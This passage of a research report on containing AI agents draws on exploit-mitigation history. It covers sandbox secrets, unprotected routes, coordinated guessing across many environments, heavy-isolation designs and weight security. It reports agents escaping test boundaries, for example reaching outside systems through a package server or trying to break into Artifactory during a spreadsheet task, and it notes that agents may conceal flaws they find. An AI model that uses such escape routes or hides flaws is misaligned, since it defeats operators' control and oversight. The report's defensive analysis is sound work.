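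The list of cases also depends on who looked and who chose to publish. Many of the incidents took place between January and June, so the disclosures after July reflect a search for old cases more than a sudden change in behaviour. Outsiders discovered the messages on wikis, and Google kept its cases private for about two months. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said agents had exceeded their test boundaries before, and were surprised that AI companies could not see it happening in real time.

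Most of the cases come from tests that reward breaking into computers, with safety filters turned off. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions it gives customers. But the Medicare and visa cases began with ordinary work, as did one of the earliest warnings at OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the linked files and tried to break into Artifactory to get them.

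Disclosures of escapes reveal little about barriers that worked. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests run inside its own sandbox software and found that no model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had used some configuration errors. In the Hugging Face attack, agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. They had full control inside the customer's container, but Modal said its own isolation held.

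## Which lessons carry over to containing a capable model

Almost all the evidence about exploit mitigations comes from people attacking other people's software. Five patterns in this evidence might also hold for AI agents, and each leads to a prediction about the systems that confine them.

### Removing errors will work better than blocking steps

A sandbox that cannot have memory errors should hold longer than one that leaves them in place and blocks a step of the exploit. Safe Rust, CHERI and seL4 all remove errors, and none has a known general bypass. Tests by Jacobs and colleagues suggest that this advantage would carry over to new environments. Only a handful of the 40 defences they examined blocked every path to an attacker's goal without help from other protections, such as non-executable memory. These included safe Rust and CCured, a tool that adds memory-safety checks to C.

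But this prediction covers only memory errors. Most of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used on the way to Hugging Face were logic errors, which no programming language prevents. A boundary also depends on software that its designers did not write. Firecracker is written in Rust, but the escapes of 2026 went through the host's Linux kernel, which is mostly C. Memory-safe sandboxes will probably prevent escapes through the sandbox's own memory errors, but not those that come from logic errors, wrong settings or the software underneath.

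### Secrets will leak

Canaries, ASLR, pointer authentication and random memory tags all rely on a secret and fail once an attacker learns it or can guess it safely. Operators should therefore expect an agent that runs code on a machine to learn the secrets that the machine's defences depend on.

Hiding a secret more thoroughly does not always help. Jacobs and colleagues describe a scheme that replaced the addresses of functions with meaningless identifiers, so that a leak would reveal no addresses. An attacker could still copy an identifier elsewhere and make the program call the wrong function, without knowing where that function was.

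Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected secrecy to work better against a contained AI than against ordinary attackers, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. They suggested withholding material such as manuals for the software it runs on, but acknowledged that an AI able to experiment might work out its surroundings without them. Withholding such material is hard now because companies train models on much of the public internet, which includes the source code of Linux, and an agent that writes software needs the manuals for its work.

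Passwords and random keys are easier to protect than the design of a sandbox because the operator can create them after training and replace them often. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials. At OpenAI, many agents shared one login to the package server.

### Agents will use the routes that nobody protected

As phones and browsers became harder to attack, attackers turned to firewalls and routers. An agent can make a similar switch inside a single environment. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, it went through the package server instead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists common ways to bypass a main security system, including a wrong setting, a less secure copy of the same data and a weaker way to log in.

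*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the organisation's oversight. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. Chu also sorted attacks by how long they take to have an effect, from a single exchange to many sessions, which gave 28 combinations of layer and timing. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu sorted the 116 surveyed papers alone and mostly left out vendors' own reports, so companies may have defences that the survey missed.

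However, agents may move less than criminals do, because a criminal who cannot break into one company can try thousands of others, while an agent in a sandbox has only that sandbox's exits. If the operator can list them all, it can close most of them and watch the rest. Android's limits on apps kept GPT-5.6 Sol away from most candidate flaws in this way. The prediction therefore applies most strongly to environments with many connections, which are also where agents are most useful.

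### Defences with gaps will fail at the gaps

One Office library without ASLR was enough to defeat ASLR on Windows, and unprotected Rust code can undo CFI in a C program. Agent environments have similar gaps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list can give an agent access to resources or commands it shouldn't have. They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, because anyone who later takes over part of the system can keep using an approval that should have expired.

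Many graphics processors lack non-executable memory and read-only code, as Jacobs and colleagues note. This gap matters particularly for AI because most models run on these processors. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues were worried about the processors' drivers because they are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. Giving an agent's programs direct access to a graphics processor adds the processor and its drivers to the trusted computing base.

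However, gaps were common partly because vendors had to support software that other people had compiled. Microsoft, for example, could not block every program built without ASLR support. An operator with one standard environment can check each component and exclude any that lack protection, so this prediction is weaker for small, uniform systems than for Windows or Android.

### Bypasses will come sooner

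The first public bypasses of canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR took between one and five months. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. The models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Neither test included the browser's process sandbox.

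Some of the old intervals, such as CFI's nine years, were long because few people were looking for weaknesses. Models make that search easier, so obscurity will protect a defence less.

Defenders can test their designs with the same models before release. If they do, the weakest designs should fail in testing, and those that reach customers might last longer than earlier ones did. The time from publication to first bypass will probably shrink, but the time from default deployment to a general bypass could shrink or grow. Faster attacks don't invalidate a correct proof, such as the one for CHERI's capabilities.

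### How a contained model differs from a human attacker

Many mitigations are meant to block code execution by an attacker who can only send data. But an agent's operator usually lets it run code from the start. Canaries and CFI then provide no protection in programs the agent writes, because it can leave them out. These defences matter only in software the agent might attack, such as the kernel or a package server.

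An operator may also run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies can divide up a search. When Anthropic looks for flaws, it tells each copy to concentrate on a different file. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand such searches on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash the system remotely, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

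Microsoft argues that mitigations work by making exploits unprofitable. That reasoning suits a company that wants fewer attacks on its customers overall, but it is less useful to an operator for whom a single escape could be a disaster. A model trying to finish a task may also never compare the effort an exploit takes with its value.

The operator pays for the computing that a contained model uses, so the operator can limit how much the model spends on an attack. No software vendor could limit a human attacker's budget. In the Android study, a spending limit ended most of the failed attempts to write an exploit.

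### Ten thousand environments

Suppose a barrier depends on a 16-bit secret, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and an environment shuts down after three wrong guesses. An agent in a single environment would succeed about 0.005 per cent of the time, which looks safe enough.

Now suppose that the operator runs 10,000 such environments, each with its own secret and its own limit of three guesses. The agents can make 30,000 guesses between them, and the chance that at least one is right is

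1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^30,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

The operator can reduce this by stopping every environment when any one raises an alarm. How much that helps depends on how many guesses the agents make before everything stops.

| When all the environments stop | Guesses made | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| At the first wrong guess | 1 | 0.0015% |
| After 100 guesses | 100 | 0.15% |
| After 1,000 guesses | 1,000 | 1.5% |
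| After one guess in every environment | 10,000 | 14% |
| Only when each reaches its own limit | 30,000 | 37% |

If all 10,000 agents guess at the same moment, the first alarm comes too late to stop the others, and the chance that at least one guess succeeds is 14 per cent. An operator can lower the risk by starting environments in small batches and holding back the next batch if a problem appears in the current one.

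The risk is higher if all 10,000 environments start from the same saved image and share one secret, because agents that can exchange messages never need to repeat a guess. Their chance of success rises to 46 per cent, and the right guess works in every environment. The Apache server in the 2004 experiment had the same weakness because its child processes shared a memory layout. Giving each environment its own secret, with 14 more random bits, would bring the overall risk back below 0.005 per cent, even without a shared alarm.

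A shared alarm is practical only if false alarms are rare. If each environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, 10,000 environments will produce about ten a day. To get only one every hundred days, each environment's daily chance has to fall to one in a million. Babcock and colleagues warned that if tripwires (monitors that shut an AI down when something looks wrong) seemed to give false alarms, developers might ignore or disable them.

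The calculation assumes that the operator notices every wrong guess. PACMAN and TikTag bypassed secrets of this kind by making guesses that went undetected. An agent that finds a flaw in the barrier does not need to guess. Because the environments run the same software, the flaw will probably work in all of them.

### What an operator can do that vendors could not

An operator can decide what its agents need and remove the rest, including kernel features such as io_uring that most tasks can do without. Browser and Windows developers have less freedom to do this, because a browser has to display almost any web page and Windows has to run decades of old programs. But the operator has to leave enough in place for the agents to be useful. OpenAI's agents had a package server because they needed packages. Babcock and colleagues warned that researchers would break a security-critical part of a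 container if it got in the way of their work.

Operators can also use defences that vendors found too slow, such as complete memory safety for C, which slows programs by 116 per cent on average. The programs an agent runs may account for only a small part of its running cost, with the model's own computation making up the rest. If the programs account for 5 per cent, a 116 per cent slowdown adds about 6 per cent to the total. The agent would also wait longer for results, and complete memory safety works only for software the operator can recompile.

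Competition could still discourage AI companies from paying even modest costs. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes that Anthropic still had allow lists for outgoing internet connections as a goal, and that the leading companies had only planned several of the controls it recommends. Firewalls have offered such lists for decades, so price and technical difficulty cannot fully explain the delay.

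Another advantage is that an AI company can halt all its test runs, whereas Google cannot switch off every copy of Chrome when one crashes. But the company has to be willing to halt the runs. The AI Security Institute stopped every run after an alert, while OpenAI let a test continue after an alert in June. A rule set in advance would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

Finally, operators can use AI to find flaws in a sandbox before they put an agent inside it. Carlini and colleagues compare this with fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. The Anthropic team expects language models to favour defenders in the long run too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". A sandbox's operator is better placed than most defenders during that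 transition, because it can install a fix on its own machines without waiting for millions of customers to update.

A new model may find flaws that every earlier model missed. The AI Security Institute's hardened network kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so searching for flaws with only the older model would have made the network look much safer than it was. An operator could ask the new model to examine its own sandbox, but the six agencies warn that an agent may conceal flaws it discovers instead of reporting them.

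### Light, medium and heavy containment

Researchers wrote about these problems well before there were models to contain. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for it. He claimed only that a more secure environment "might delay" harm from a superintelligent AI. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had earlier argued that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" in the long run.

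Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment was not a permanent solution. They wanted it so that researchers could safely test an AI while making it trustworthy by other means. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the contained AI would be superintelligent, and therefore called for extreme measures. Babcock and colleagues added two less demanding levels of containment that developers might use.

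| Level | Burden on developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, independent supervision in real time |
| Heavy | Severe | A few yes-or-no answers as the only output, or a data centre in a very remote place |

Heavy containment limits even what the AI can tell people. Slides by Babcock on the website of MIRI, an AI research institute, describe the strictest policy as asking the AI a few multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room for hidden messages or tricks. Ten yes-or-no answers can convey only 1,024 messages. The first few lines of a program can take far more forms than that, so an agent that writes programs would be useless under this policy.

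By this classification, most agents now run under light containment. Babcock and colleagues doubted that it would hold a superintelligence, because every major sandbox and virtual machine product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They proposed combining different kinds of barrier with intrusion detection, so that no single flaw would be enough for an escape and failed attempts would be detected. They also noted that cutting an AI off from the internet doesn't protect the monitoring system or the test results from tampering. Informal experiments, in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, suggested to them that it would be difficult to stop an AI from persuading people to let it out.

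*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is a detailed design for relatively heavy isolation. It proposes running the model and the software that supervises it on separate processor cores with separate memory and caches. This would remove the shared hardware that attacks such as Spectre exploit. The supervisor could pause the model and inspect its memory, and every request the model made to a network, disk or graphics processor would go through the supervisor. The model could not create new executable code on its own cores.

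The design has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to destroying the hardware. If the supervisor and the control console lose contact, cables disconnect and the machine shuts down. Seven administrators share control. Any three can tighten the restrictions, but five must agree to loosen them, in case the model has deceived some of them.

*Guillotine* uses nearly all the operator's advantages, but Mickens and colleagues expect companies to resist the burden, so they propose making such systems compulsory for dangerous models and reducing the legal liability of companies that comply. Even then, the design would depend on a detector of misbehaviour, which the paper treats as a separate component that somebody else will supply. It also confines the machine that runs the model, while an agent's programs often run elsewhere. Those programs would need their own sandbox, and the supervisor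 would have to decide which of the model's many requests to them were safe.

### Whether containment can be proved

Some researchers think that testing will never be enough against a very capable AI, and want mathematical proof instead. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that people should build powerful AI only into systems that provably meet human requirements. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI could search for one and a small trusted program could check it. Even a superintelligence could not break a correct proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework, in which a verifier proves that an AI meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world.

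An older result seems to rule this out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. A program that runs a second, harmless program and then does something harmful causes harm only if the second program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can always tell whether the combined program is harmful.

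The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues is about arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot verify. Rust's compiler and Native Client's verifier both do this, so they also reject some harmless programs. A sandbox does not need to predict what a program will do, because it limits what the program can reach. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect test for whether programs are harmful, but not a reliable way to contain them.

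Yampolskiy concludes more broadly that powerful AI systems cannot be contained. He cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", since an AI that reveals nothing is useless. This objection is stronger than the theorem because operators want results from a model, and any channel that carries results can also carry something harmful.

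Critics of the provable approach have mostly objected that a proof may not hold in the real world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about a mathematical model, and that nobody has a model of people, biology or even complicated machinery accurate enough to guarantee safety. seL4 supports both sides, since its developers proved important properties of a real kernel, but the proofs assume correct hardware and do not cover timing.

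Much of the disagreement is about what the proof should show. Researchers have several times proved narrow statements about software, such as that a program cannot write to a particular region of memory. Proving that an AI will not harm anyone would require a definition of harm and a theory of how the world works. *Guillotine* calls only for a narrow proof, that its supervising software is correct. That software would be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor because it would not share its processors with the model. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which a large AI company could afford. Such a proof would still not stop the model from persuading an administrator to let it out.

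### Guidance on isolating agents and protecting weights

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists isolation, gradual deployment and human approval for important actions among the recommendations.

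One of the agencies' examples is a purchasing agent with access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The attack involves no memory error, so it could succeed even if every exploit mitigation worked as designed.

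The agencies want organisations to treat this as ordinary cybersecurity, using established methods such as layered defences and minimal privileges. Much of the evidence on mitigations supports that approach. M3AAWG goes further and tells designers to "presume breach" by arranging a sandbox so that one compromised agent cannot reach other agents or valuable systems. It also wants the kernel or hypervisor to enforce the security rules, rather than the agent's own software.

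Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks does not help a company that has to test whether its model can break into computers. The basic controls are also not yet common. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on agents that do security work and concluded that researchers had built agents able to act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

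A separate group of proposals concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy of the model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest, Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, government and other fields are working on the standard and a plan for reaching it. The institute describes its goal as both security and containment.

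A model that tried to copy itself elsewhere would have to get its weights past the same controls a thief would. The size of the weights helps the defender. If they take up a terabyte and the operator limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying them out takes about three months. Other secrets are smaller, and RAND notes that the ideas behind a model are much harder to contain than its weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

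A traffic limit that protects a model's weights does little to stop an agent from attacking other computers. A thousand-byte login request would pass through the same limited connection in less than a hundredth of a second. To stop such attacks, the operator has to control where the agent can connect and what it can do there.
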